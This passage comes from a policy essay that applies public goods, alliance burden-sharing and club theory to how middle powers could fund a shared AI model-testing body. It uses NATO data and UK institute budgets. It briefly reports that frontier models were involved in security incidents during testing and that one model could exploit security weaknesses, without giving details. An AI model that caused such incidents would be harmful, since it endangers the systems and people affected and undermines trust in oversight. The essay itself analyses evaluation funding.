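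Compulsory payments can fail for the same reason. If an outside authority took 10 from each state and spent it on the shared good, each state would cut its voluntary payment by 10. The University of Pisa's *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, calls this one-for-one crowding out. In AI testing, governments might pay subscriptions to a shared body and cut their national institutes' budgets by the same amount, leaving the world with no more testing than before. A subscription raises total spending only if it is larger than what the member would have spent anyway.

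Faias and colleagues also describe a case in which non-payers can gain by giving money to a member that contributes. Suppose that only one of three members contributes, and the other two each give it 1. The contributor is now 2 richer and will spend some of that on the good. If the extra spending is worth more than 1 to each donor, all three are better off. This becomes easier to achieve as the number of non-payers grows. Small states might therefore do better to support an existing institute in a larger country than to found a new organisation, provided their money did not simply replace funding from the institute's own government.

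Income effects spread the burden more widely when the good is more expensive relative to income. In the two-state example, the good takes a third of all income. If each state wanted to devote only 1 per cent of its resources to it, the richer would pay 1 and the poorer nothing, because the poorer would want 1 per cent of 81, or 0.81, and already gets 1 for free. AI testing costs far less than 1 per cent of national income, so income effects should do little to make smaller states contribute, unless the relevant budget is that of the ministry that pays, which is much smaller than the country's.

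The theory does not fit ordinary giving well. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that, under the theory, the share of people who contribute should shrink towards zero as the population grows. Charities in large countries have many donors, so he concluded that people must also give for other reasons. Bernheim (1986) likewise found that assuming givers care only about the total raised leads to untenable conclusions. Governments may also have reasons to pay that are unrelated to the total.

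### What NATO's members paid

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO, the North American and European military alliance. If members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, the forces that deter attacks are a public good within the alliance. Larger countries have more to protect, so the theory predicts that they will spend a larger share of their national product on defence.

In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its gross national product on defence. Britain spent 7 per cent, West Germany 5.5, Italy 4.1, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7. The United States had about 60 per cent of the fourteen countries' combined product but paid about 71 per cent of their defence spending. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked the countries by size and by the share of product they spent on defence, and found a correlation of 0.49 between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means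 they are unrelated. With so few countries, a correlation of 0.49 is only just high enough to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Portugal has a large effect on this figure. It was the second-smallest of the fourteen but had the second-highest defence share, at 7.7 per cent. Without it, the correlation is about 0.73. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, its colony at the time. That spending served Portugal's own aims, though it may also have strengthened the alliance somewhat as a by-product.

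The pattern was similar at the United Nations, although the UN tells its members what to pay. Among 97 members in 1961, larger economies tended to come closer to paying their full assessments or to exceed them, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, one set of figures showed a strong correlation between a donor's size and the share of income it gave, but the correlation in another set fell just short of statistical significance.

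NATO members paid for their shared supply depots and pipelines by agreed percentages, so a country that wanted another pipeline did not have to pay for all of it. Here the pattern reversed, and smaller members paid a larger share of their income than larger ones (a correlation of −0.54). This supports the theory, but smaller members may also have paid more because many of them got more out of the facilities, which were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

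The large members also could not easily make a believable threat to leave the small ones undefended, because an ally that fell to the enemy would have made the enemy stronger. Olson and Zeckhauser saw no use in moral appeals, because they thought the small allies were following their interests just as the large ones were. They allowed that, as an exception, a country in a major war may keep up its full effort even when its allies do more, as Britain did when the United States mobilised between 1941 and 1944.

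The NATO figures do not support the extreme version of the theory, in which only the member that values defence most pays for it. Denmark spent 3.3 per cent of its national product on defence, a large share for a country that could in theory have relied on the Americans. Income effects are one explanation, since defence was expensive enough for them to matter. The other is that some of the spending also brought benefits specific to Denmark.

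### Did the allies pay for the alliance or for themselves?

Todd Sandler and several co-authors developed the second explanation into the joint product model, in which one purchase can produce both a public good and a private benefit for the buyer. A nuclear missile may deter an attack on every ally, whereas a coastal patrol mainly protects the coast it patrols. The larger the private benefit, the more each country has to buy for itself, whatever its size. Sandler's *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (1993) surveys a quarter-century of work on the two models.

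The main evidence for the joint product model is that NATO's burden became more evenly shared. Sandler and Forbes found a correlation between size and defence share of 0.32 in 1960 and 0.10 in 1975, according to the review in Plümper and Neumayer (2015), *Free-riding in alliances*. Sandler and Forbes attributed the fall to NATO's move in 1967 from the threat of all-out nuclear retaliation to a more flexible response, which relied more on forces that protect particular places. However, the correlations depend heavily on the data used. Olson and Zeckhauser had calculated 0.64 for 1960 from a different set of figures.

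Plümper and Neumayer think that such comparisons cannot show free-riding. Unlike Denmark, the United States has military interests all over the world, so it would spend a larger share of its income on defence even without NATO. The high American figure may therefore also reflect private benefits, such as the ability to fight wars in Asia.

Plümper and Neumayer looked at changes in spending instead of levels. For 1956 to 1988, they estimated how strongly each smaller ally responded when the United States increased its military budget, and when the Soviet Union increased its own by more than the Americans did. They counted an ally as a free-rider unless it fully matched either kind of increase or made up the difference by responding partly to both. All but one of the smaller allies were free-riders by this definition, but the smallest did not free-ride more than the middle-sized ones. Once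 they excluded Portugal as an outlier, free-riding was less pronounced in countries near the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and more pronounced in those far from Moscow.

They acknowledge that their method could make a country that started out paying very little look generous merely for increasing its budget as fast as everyone else. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the view that free-riding depends on size. It is less of a problem for the underlying theory, because Olson and Zeckhauser had already said that a country near the enemy might value defence more than its size would suggest. But a border with the Warsaw Pact also made a country's troops more useful for its own defence, so the finding does not show whether Norway, for instance, was spending to support the alliance or to protect itself.

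Studies of other alliances also leave the question open. In *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, Elias (2017) examined 144 US requests to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode on 45 per cent of them, and whether they did so depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit, which fits the economic theory well. But according to a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, summarised in PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances*, earlier tests left little reliable evidence that small members free-ride.

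A small contribution can also be part of a bargain. *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, by Lanoszka, argues that if European allies appear to free-ride, it is because they agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for American protection. Military budgets do not show this concession. Similarly, a state that gave a testing body its best researchers or access to a developer could look like a free-rider in the body's accounts.

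Laboratory work suggests that a common opponent reduces free-riding. In the *Brothers in Arms* (2010) experiments, alliance members free-rode far less than the theory predicts, even though they could not talk to each other and did not play repeatedly. Their solidarity could fade quickly once the outside enemy was gone. AI testing has no single enemy, although a serious incident might reduce free-riding for a while.

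### What governments spend on testing AI

Britain spends much more on AI testing than the United States does. The size version of the theory predicts that the United States will spend the most, because it has the largest economy and therefore a great deal to lose from a dangerous model.

The British government gave its AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* puts the equivalent American agency's budget at $10 million a year and calls the British institute the best-funded of its kind in the world. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the British budget was worth about $89 million, nearly nine times the American figure.

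The gap is wider relative to national income. If national income is roughly £3 trillion in Britain and $30 trillion in the United States, Britain spent about £22 on its institute for every £1 million of income, and the United States about 33 cents for every $1 million, a ratio of more than sixty to one. The American figure may understate the country's effort, since other agencies could be testing models under their own budgets, but they would have to spend a great deal to close the gap.

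Even Britain spends only about 0.002 per cent of its national income on its AI testing institute, whereas the United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence in 1964. Britain can easily afford its institute. Many countries without one on that scale could afford it too, so if they hold back, it is not for lack of money.

The British institute has used the money to build a large team. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, it has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. For a time, DSIT planned to cut the institute's funding slightly from 2026/27, to £60 million a year through 2029/30.

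In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that concern had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. If the government spread the new money evenly over the four years of the existing plan, the institute would have £90 million a year.

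Two countries are too few to test a correlation, and Mint's ranking is a columnist's unaudited claim. A proper test would compare spending by the institutes of the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Australia on the same basis, and separate model testing from their other work. But if the ranking is right, the United States and the European Union both spend less on testing than a country with a far smaller economy, the reverse of what Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO.

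The theory could still account for Britain's spending if Britain values testing more than other countries do (a higher v), but nobody has measured v independently, so this explanation could fit any pattern of spending. In the ten-state example, the state with the highest v pays, and it need not be the largest. Public money for testing may also be worth less to the United States, which could hope to learn about models from the companies on its own soil.

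The joint product model is more informative because it accounts for benefits that only Britain gets. The institute's agreements with developers can give British officials early knowledge of what a new model can do. Its free testing software, Inspect, has helped make British methods an international reference point. Britain now coordinates the Network and has experts to draw on when governments negotiate standards. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by techUK, a British technology industry body that had lobbied for the extra money, calls the institute "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence".

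Ministers defended the October package in similar terms in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), citing British leadership, national security and less dependence on foreign technology. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, since any government presenting a budget will tell taxpayers how they benefit. Still, early knowledge and influence are real benefits that Britain would lose if it closed its institute and relied on other countries' published reports.

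The two explanations lead to different predictions about what Britain would do if other countries spent more. If Britain mainly wants the world to have enough testing, it should cut its budget as others increase theirs, just as the first of the ten states would cut its payment from 40 to 30 if another state paid 10. If it mainly wants its own expertise and influence, it should keep spending, and might spend more to stay ahead. For now, private benefits seem the better explanation because they account for a middle-sized economy outspending much larger ones, though concern about global safety may well be part of the reason too.

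National benefits may lead Britain to fund its own institute well but not to contribute generously to a shared testing body. If Britain moved money from its institute to the shared body, the money would still pay for tests, but other members would see the results at the same time and have a say in which model was tested first. A government that funds testing to gain early knowledge and influence would have good reason to keep most of its money at home.

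## Can a small group pay without a dominant state?

According to hegemonic stability theory, an influential account of international cooperation from the 1970s, countries get international public goods only while one dominant state supplies them. By this theory, a testing body of middle powers should fail because it would have no member like the United States, which paid about 71 per cent of NATO's defence spending in 1964.

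### The case for a single leader

The theory began with the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's study of the Great Depression. He treated a stable world economy as a public good that included open trade, a common international currency and proper action in a crisis. He argued that for the world economy to be stable, "there has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer" (quoted in Stone, Slantchev and London, *Choosing How to Cooperate*, 2008). Supporters pointed to the late nineteenth century, when Britain dominated the world economy, and to the years around 1950, when the United States did. Trade and foreign exchange were unusually open in both periods.

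By Olson's reasoning, a state that receives a large enough share of the benefit will pay the whole bill. Keohane (1982) pointed out in *The demand for international regimes* that relatively large states also have stronger incentives to organise everyone else.

The historical record gives the theory little support. Stone and colleagues report that tests of it on trade have had mixed results. British power was at its height when countries were turning towards bilateral deals, and the United States also preferred such deals in the 1930s, when it was newly dominant in industry. After the Second World War, cooperation on trade and finance broadened as American dominance faded. But the United States stayed in the main economic institutions throughout, whereas a shared testing body would have to cope with dominant states staying away.

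### Why Snidal thought a group could replace the leader

The political scientist Duncan Snidal challenged the theory's logic in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985) by separating two versions of it. In the benevolent version, the dominant state pays and the others enjoy the good for free. In the coercive version, it makes the others contribute, much as a government collects taxes. The theory is appealing because it suggests that everyone gains, which is plausible if the dominant state is benevolent. But a state that can force others to pay can also charge them more than the good is worth to them.

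Both versions of the theory have to assume that the good is public and that states cannot act collectively. The second assumption is close to the conclusion itself, because if small groups can never organise themselves, someone else has to do it for them. Snidal thought this assumption was likely to be false, so the theory could be wrong even about true public goods.

His alternative draws on the American economist Thomas Schelling, who studied choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with ice-hockey players who would not wear helmets even after a stick had gravely injured one of them. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, a problem that disappears if everyone wears one. Schelling used k for the smallest number of people who gain by acting together even if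 nobody else joins them. Among states, a k-group is the smallest group whose joint gain from a good covers its cost even if nobody else pays.

If ten states each gain 14.5 a year from a testing body costing 100, six of them together gain only 87, but seven gain 101.5. So k, the smallest number of states whose combined gains cover the cost, is 7. If one state gained 101 by itself, k would be 1, and that state could be Kindleberger's stabiliser. This is why Snidal called hegemonic stability a special case of international cooperation.

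He also concluded, directly contradicting the theory, that when a dominant state declines, the group as a whole may end up better off, with a fairer distribution. As long as one state pays for everything, the others have little reason to contribute, and they get only as much as that state wants for itself. In the earlier example with variable spending, the keenest of the ten states stopped at 40 million, although 145 million was best for the whole group. If that state were no longer willing to pay alone, the next three would have to choose between contributing and going without. The four would want to spend 105 million if they acted as one.

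Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive a leader's decline but called Snidal's defence of the idea ill-founded and built a different model to support it. The conclusion therefore does not depend on Snidal's model alone, although it is still only a claim about what can happen.

### A worked example with ten unequal states

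Real states differ, so suppose instead that the ten states value the testing body at 40, 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 a year. The six that value it most are labelled A to F, in that order. The body again costs 100 and has only one workable size, so spending less than 100 buys nothing and spending more adds no benefit.

No state would pay alone, since even A would lose 60. A, B and C together gain 90, which is too little to cover the bill of 100. Adding D raises the total gain to 105, so the four can pay the bill with 5 left over. They might pay 38, 29, 19 and 14, which leaves A with a net gain of 2 and the others with 1 each. If any of them stopped paying, the other three would gain at most 90 and could not cover the bill. Each of the four is therefore pivotal and has a reason to keep paying, even though the good is public.

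Now suppose that E joins and everyone's payment falls. The larger group has more money but a worse incentive problem, because either D or E can now leave without ending the body. If E leaves, the original four can still afford it. If D leaves, A, B, C and E gain exactly 100, which is just enough. If both leave, the remaining members gain only 90 and the body closes.

| Paying group | Joint gain before costs | Who could leave without ending the body? |
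|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 105 | Nobody |
| A, B, C, E | 100 | Nobody |
| A, B, D, E, F | 105 | Nobody |
| A, B, C, D, E | 115 | D or E, but not both |
| Everyone except A | 105 | Any one of the four smallest |

The last row is encouraging for middle powers, because the other nine states could barely cover the cost without the one that cares most. But the table also shows how little the theory can predict. There are 47 groups that could cover the cost but would fail if any one member left. In 45 of them, the members would only break even. Only two groups, ABCD and ABDEF, would have anything left over.

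Any group in which every member is pivotal must have a surplus smaller than its smallest member's benefit. Otherwise, that member could leave and the others' gains would still cover the cost. A small rise in costs can therefore wipe out the surplus, and for A, B, C and D a rise of 6 per cent would be enough.

A state also gains more outside a successful group than in it, so every state would like the group to exist but would prefer that others join it. When A, B, C and D pay, E gains 10 without paying, twice as much as the four payers gain together after costs.

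### Why nobody might pay

Suppose each of the ten states expects the others to contribute nothing. A could offer its full 40, but the body would still be 60 short, so A does better to keep its money, and the same is true of every other state. "Nobody pays" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no state can do better by changing only its own choice. So is the arrangement in which A, B, C and D pay. The states would prefer that arrangement, but they could easily get stuck with nobody paying.

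Hausken and Plümper's *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (1996) shows how this danger can appear as a dominant state declines. Their model of the postwar economy has three actors: the United States, the European Community and Japan. Each benefits from international economic order in proportion to its size. Providing that order costs the United States 4.2 if it acts alone. If two actors share the job, the total cost is 6.6, because they have to negotiate with and monitor each other. They estimate that between 1960 and 1975 the American share of the rich countries' economy fell from 50 to 40 per cent, while Japan's rose from 5 to 15.

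| Arrangement | Net gains in 1960 (US, Europe, Japan) | Equilibrium in 1960? | Net gains in 1975 (US, Europe, Japan) | Equilibrium in 1975? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pays alone | 0.8, 3.5, 0.5 | Yes | −0.2, 3.5, 1.5 | No |
| US and Europe share | 1.7, 0.2, 0.5 | Yes | 0.7, 0.2, 1.5 | Yes |
| Nobody pays | 0, 0, 0 | No | 0, 0, 0 | Yes |

In 1960 the United States would have supplied the good even without help, so it could not credibly threaten to stop, and Europe preferred to let it pay. By 1975 the United States would no longer pay alone, which gave Europe a reason to contribute but also made it an equilibrium for nobody to pay. Hausken and Plümper expected a delay while the old leader and its former followers argued over who would pay, and they doubted that joint leaders would reliably act together in a crisis.

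The model supports Snidal's claim that several states can replace one, but not his more optimistic claim that the group may be better off as a result. The three actors' total net gain is 4.8 when the United States pays alone and 2.4 when two actors share the payment. The whole difference comes from the cost of coordination, which Hausken and Plümper assumed and did not measure. A testing body with four members and a simple budget might avoid most of that cost, but one whose members argued over every test would not.

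Talking can help states leave the bad equilibrium, since A, B, C and D all prefer the good one. A promise to return the money if the total falls short would also remove the risk of wasting a contribution, but it would not stop E from hoping that D will pay.

### How much the future has to matter

Members of a body that asks for money every year can also keep each other paying by making next year's cooperation depend on this year's payment. Pivotal members may not need this extra incentive, but a larger group does.

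If all ten states share the cost of 100 in proportion to their benefits, each pays about 69 pence per pound of benefit. Let v be a state's yearly benefit, p its yearly payment, and δ the value it puts today on a pound of benefit next year. A state with a δ of 0.9 values next year's pound at 90 pence now.

If a state keeps paying, it gains v − p every year, and the whole stream is worth (v − p)/(1 − δ). Suppose that it stops, that reserves keep the body running for one more year, and that the others then close it for good. The state gets v once and nothing afterwards. It does better to pay if

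(v − p)/(1 − δ) ≥ v, which simplifies to δ ≥ p/v.

In the group of ten, δ must be at least 0.69. Most governments probably meet that condition over a single year, but ministers who expect to lose office soon may not.

The same calculation shows that reserves could weaken the group of four. A, B, C and D pay between 93 and 97 per cent of what the body is worth to them. If the body closes as soon as one of them stops paying, they need no patience to keep paying. But if reserves keep it open for a year, each member's δ must be at least as high as the share it pays, which is 0.93 to 0.97. Reserves help a body keep its staff, but they also make skipping a payment more tempting.

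With a δ of 0.9, closing the body for three years, rather than for ever, would be enough to deter any of the ten from cheating, if they believed the threat. If E stopped paying, the other nine could carry on and gain 35 a year, a stream worth 350. Or they could close the body for three years and then gain about 42 a year with E paying again, a stream worth about 305. They would do better to carry on, so E would not believe the threat. If A stopped paying, the others would gain only 5 a year by carrying on, a stream worth 50, whereas a closure that brought A back would be worth about 238. The threat is therefore credible against members whose departure would hurt the others most, but not against small ones.

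Stone and colleagues found the same difficulty in a more general model of repeated contributions. The leader in their model is the largest state, but it is not big enough to gain by acting alone, so a middle power could fill the role. The leader proposes how much effort each member should make, and any state can choose to contribute nothing. Smaller states drop out if the leader asks for more, but asking for less makes its threat to stop the whole project over one missed contribution less credible.

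The simulations used thousands of randomly generated sets of states, with the leader's size ranging from about a third to half of the others' combined wealth. A larger leader demanded more but kept a smaller coalition. Where many small states surrounded the leader, those that cooperated held 32 to 44 per cent of the non-leaders' combined wealth. Where there were fewer states of more varied size, including larger ones, the figure was 54 to 62 per cent. A testing body may therefore do better to start with a few substantial contributors than with a long list of small ones. The simulations assume that every member knows what the others gain and can see what they do, which is much harder to achieve between real governments.

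### Can cooperation outlast the state that built it?

Institutions can make those conditions more realistic, which was Robert Keohane's main argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). As Stone and colleagues summarise it, a dominant state may build an institution and give it to the world for free, and other states can then use it to cooperate after the founder declines. An institution sets out what each member owes, shows who has fallen behind and gives members a place to settle disputes. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did much of this for world trade without enforcement powers.

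Faster detection of nonpayment makes cooperation possible among governments that care less about the future. If members of the group of ten review payments only every other year, a state can get two years of free testing before the others react. The condition becomes δ² ≥ p/v, and the minimum δ rises from 0.69 to 0.83. Annual accounts that every member can inspect would bring it back down and would cost little.

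Keohane's argument still leaves the founding unexplained, because it starts after the dominant state has paid for it. Gowa (1989) makes this point in a footnote to *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* by putting the word "After" in Keohane's title, *After Hegemony*, in capitals. Middle powers would have to found their own testing body or adapt an existing one. The Network is the obvious candidate, since the United States helped to start it and the other members kept testing together without American help. They inherited contacts and working methods, which should make a joint body cheaper to set up, but they did not inherit a budget.

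### Bargaining, bluffing and elections

Gowa thought that Snidal and other critics had overstated their case against hegemonic stability theory. She was writing about free trade, but her reply applies to any small group. The theory's assumptions may be too strong, but they reflect real obstacles. Each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and each state knows things about its own interests that the others do not.

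Both obstacles appear in the ten-state example once governments have to negotiate. D and E would each prefer the other to be the fourth payer. Even after A, B, C and D agree to be the group that pays, they must divide a surplus of 5. Equal payments of 25 would cost C and D more than they gain, though an equal split looks fair. Each state could hold out for a better deal, so the negotiations could last a long time.

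Stone and colleagues note that the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank set contributions by rules that roughly follow economic size. Such a rule can reduce haggling over each country's share, but a large country that cares little about AI testing may refuse to pay. Another state could fill the gap if it cared enough to pay more than its share.

Uncertain valuations are harder to deal with, because nobody can check what a testing body is worth to a government. C might claim to value it at 15 when the true figure is 20. The claims would then add up to exactly 100 and C would pay less. If B also claimed 25 when its true value was 30, the total would fall to 95, and the four might abandon a body that was really worth 105 to them. A larger group would have more room for bluffing, but more of its members could leave safely. Governments might also not know their own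 valuations, since the benefit depends on dangers that testers have not yet found. A short trial with a small budget would teach them something about that benefit before they committed for longer.

Elections could also break up the group. Suppose each of the four payers has a 5 per cent chance every year of electing a government that withdraws. The chance that all four stay for another year is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so the group would last a little over five years on average. A record of loyal payment offers limited protection. Gowa cites the economist Lester Telser's argument that past goodwill invites cheating and that the prospect of future gains is what deters it.

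Snidal's own reasoning offers a reply to this objection. If D left, E or F could take its place. If A left, the other nine would still gain 105 between them. States that had been free-riding would find that the body now depended on them, as followers do when a leader declines. It is less certain that they would act in time, because testers can find other jobs faster than nine governments can agree on a new budget.

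### Which states could form the group?

British and Canadian ministers have made the most direct political case for middle-power cooperation. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the British institute after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. She added that nobody should see this work as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

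Britain and Canada went a step further in October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces closer sharing of information on frontier models, including through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership for sensitive reports. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had gathered like-minded ministers in September to discuss cooperation on AI safety. The announcement commits the two governments only to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and it mentions no joint budget. If they do test models together, however, each will learn what the other's work is worth, which would reduce the uncertainty about valuations.

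*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that middle powers should pool the capabilities that require scale and keep control over how they use AI at home. It lists testing as a possible shared effort, alongside computing power, research and large training runs. A full programme for industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and testing would be among the cheapest items. If four countries equally split the £66 million that the British institute received for 2025/26, each would pay £16.5 million, which Britain, France, Germany or Canada could easily afford.

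The likely members are less clear. Kendall's list has France, Germany and Canada, while Brookings would build its coalition around Japan, South Korea and Europe. The Dutch government's list of signatories to the Paris declaration includes Britain, France, Canada and Japan but not Germany or South Korea. This is the membership problem from the ten-state example, except that here the values are unknown. Brookings also warns that European states already compete over who will pay for AI projects, who will host them and whose companies will benefit.

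As long as Britain keeps paying for its existing institute, countries that can learn from the institute's work have little reason to fund a body of the same size. Their position resembles Europe's in 1960 in the Hausken and Plümper model. A shared body would be more attractive to them if it did work that Britain was unwilling to fund alone, such as testing more models or using more languages.

The United States could also affect the outcome from outside. Brookings expects Washington to pressure an independent coalition, and describes a draft letter in which the State Department tells partners in an American-led technology initiative not to join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It is unclear whether officials sent the letter, whose immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation. Even mild pressure could matter to a group with a small surplus. If D expected to lose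 6 in American goodwill by joining, D's value would fall from 15 to 9, and A, B, C and D would no longer gain enough to pay.

BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports similar doubts among experts and officials, most of them unnamed, who met at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026. Many wanted middle powers to form an authority separate from the United States and China. One policy adviser complained that little meaningful follow-up had come after the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to work together in a speech in Davos. The adviser added that nothing would happen if Carney demanded a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the necessary chips. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United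 States could lead one.

The adviser thought the lack of leverage was a reason to build a coalition. Franklin (2026), in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that middle powers could win support for basic safeguards, first from China and perhaps later from a different American government, but admits that the argument relies on "a heavy dose of hope". A testing body needs less power than either plan, because its members can pay for evaluations even if they cannot stop a company from building a model. But a few governments must still commit money knowing that others will benefit for free. The clearest sign that a k-group was forming would be a government offering a stated sum on condition that named partners also paid. Neither Kendall's remarks nor the October partnership included such an offer.

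## Can excluding non-payers solve free-riding?

If states that didn't pay for a testing body got nothing from it, a government couldn't rely on others to fund it and would join whenever membership was worth more to it than the fee. The economic theory of clubs explains how such a body can fund itself and how many members it should have. The theory only partly helps with AI testing, because although a testing body could easily refuse to run tests for a state that hadn't paid, its members would often want outsiders to hear its warnings.

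### How large should a club be?

In the early 1960s, economists had models of purely private and purely public goods, but no general theory of the goods in between. The economist James Buchanan offered one in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). A purely private good is best used by one person or family. A group sharing a purely public good can never be too large, because each newcomer takes nothing from the others and may help to pay. Buchanan thought that few goods, if any, were that public. For something like a swimming pool, the best number of users is somewhere in between, and his theory is about how to find it.

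In his main example, the members are identical and share the cost equally. Every newcomer lowers the others' payments but also gets in their way. Let X be the amount of the good, s the number of members, B(X, s) what membership is worth to each of them, and C(X) the total cost. Each member then gains B(X, s) − C(X)/s. In this simplified version of Buchanan's model, the gain is greatest when two conditions hold:

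Provision: s × (rise in B from one more unit of X) = cost of that unit

Size: fall in B from one more member = C(X)/s²

The provision condition is again Samuelson's rule, here for identical members. In the size condition, C(X)/s² is roughly what each member saves when another joins. The club should therefore grow until the crowding from one more member harms each existing member as much as the lower fee helps them. Both conditions must hold at once, because the best number of members depends on how much of the shared good the club provides.

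Suppose a testing body has a team that costs F a year, and each member's requests cause delays that cost every member t. With s members, each one bears a total cost of

F/s + ts

which is lowest when s = √(F/t). If F is 100 and t is 4, the best size is √25, or five members.

| Members | Share of the team's cost | Cost of delays | Total for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 4 | 25 | 16 | 41 |
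| 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 24 | 40.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The fifth member lowers each of the others' fees by 5 and adds 4 to their losses from delay. A sixth would lower fees by only 3.3 and add another 4 in losses, so five is the best size. Four or six members would do almost as well, but ten would clearly be too many for one team.

The best size is larger if members get in each other's way less. If t were 1 instead of 4, the best size would be ten, and if t were close to zero, there would be almost no limit. A body that mainly wrote reports should therefore admit as many paying members as it could find, while one that mainly ran tests on request should stay small or hire more testers.

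Hiring a second team would double the cost to 200 and might halve the delays, reducing t to 2. The best size would then be ten, and each member would bear 40, as before. On these numbers, one body for ten states does no better than two separate bodies for five states each. In practice, two bodies would each need a secure site and agreements with developers, which favours a single body, but ten governments usually take longer than five to agree.

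Buchanan noted that his theory applies only to members who decide whether to join based on the costs and benefits of the good itself, not on the company of other members. Some governments would probably join a testing body partly to align themselves with their allies, a motive his theory leaves out.

### Charging members for what they use

Real states value a testing body differently, so an equal fee can make a club collapse even if the club can exclude every non-payer. In the earlier example, the body costs 100, and the ten states value it at 40, 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5. An equal fee would be 10, so the four states that value membership at only 5 would leave. The remaining six would owe about 17 each, and three more would leave. The fee would then rise to about 33, which only the state that values the body at 40 would pay, and it would not pay the full 100 alone. The body would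 close even though it was worth 145 to the ten states together.

Charging each state 69 pence per pound of benefit it receives would keep all ten as members. But nobody can observe how much a government values a testing body. According to *Retrospectives*, an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, Buchanan had this difficulty in mind. He rejected the idea that an outside observer could know people's preferences, and intended clubs to let each person pay an individual price.

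Charging for use is one way to do this. Economists after Buchanan extended his model to members who differ and who can choose how much to use the good. In *Club theory*, Sandler and Tschirhart (1997) survey this work and later research on clubs whose members know things the club does not or are unsure how much they will use the good. In the standard version, every member pays the same price per use, so heavy users pay more in total. The price equals the total cost, across all members, of the delay that one more use causes.

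In the example with five identical members, each member's requests cost 4 to each of the five, so the price is 20. Five payments of 20 come to 100, which exactly covers the cost of the team because the club is at its best size. With only three members, the same rule gives a price of 12 and raises only 36, so each member would also have to pay a flat membership fee of about 21. If the club charged only a flat fee, members would keep requesting tests until one more was worth nothing to them, and the queue would grow.

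A price per test would make it harder for governments to understate how much they value testing. A state that valued the body at 20 but claimed 15 could cut its bill only by ordering fewer tests. The method doesn't work for confidential reports. One more reader causes almost no crowding, so the price would be close to zero, and a government cannot judge a report's value until it has read it.

Some members might deserve a discount. A learned society may admit a famous scholar for free because the other members gain more from her presence than they lose from crowding. Britain's institute would bring its testers and its agreements with developers, so a shared body might reasonably charge Britain less or count these contributions as payment.

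### What could a testing body keep for its members?

An exclusive benefit is one that a state receives only while it is a paying member. If a state leaves and the body carries on without it, the state loses only these benefits, so it will stay only if they are worth at least its fee.

The ten states pay 69 pence per pound of benefit, so at least 69 per cent of the benefit must be exclusive to members to keep them from leaving. A state that gains 10 a year and pays 6.9 will leave if 4 of the 10 comes from reports that anyone can read, because it would lose 6 and save 6.9. A pivotal member has a further reason to stay, but none of the ten is pivotal when all of them pay.

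Six possible benefits of a shared testing body differ in how effectively non-payers could be excluded from them. No such body exists, so these ratings are based on the nature of each benefit rather than on experience.

| Benefit | Against leaks | Against publication | Against sharing between allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential findings | Weak | None after publication | Weak |
| Early warnings | Moderate, because a leak may come too late to help | None once a repair is public | Weak |
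| Tests that a member requests | Strong for the right to ask, weak for the results | Strong for the right to ask | Moderate |
| Trained staff | Strong, unless they change jobs | Strong | Moderate |
| Shared computing power | Strong | Strong | Strong if the body checks who uses it |
| A vote on priorities | Strong | Strong | Moderate, because a member may vote as an ally asks |

Confidential findings would be hard to keep within a shared testing body because governments already share such material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected national institutes to share their results at least confidentially with partners, and probably with the public after removing some details. Britain and Canada have since agreed to share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. If Britain and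 Canada joined the body, its findings could reach the other three governments without a leak. The body could forbid members to pass findings on, but few British governments would put that rule ahead of their closest intelligence partnership.

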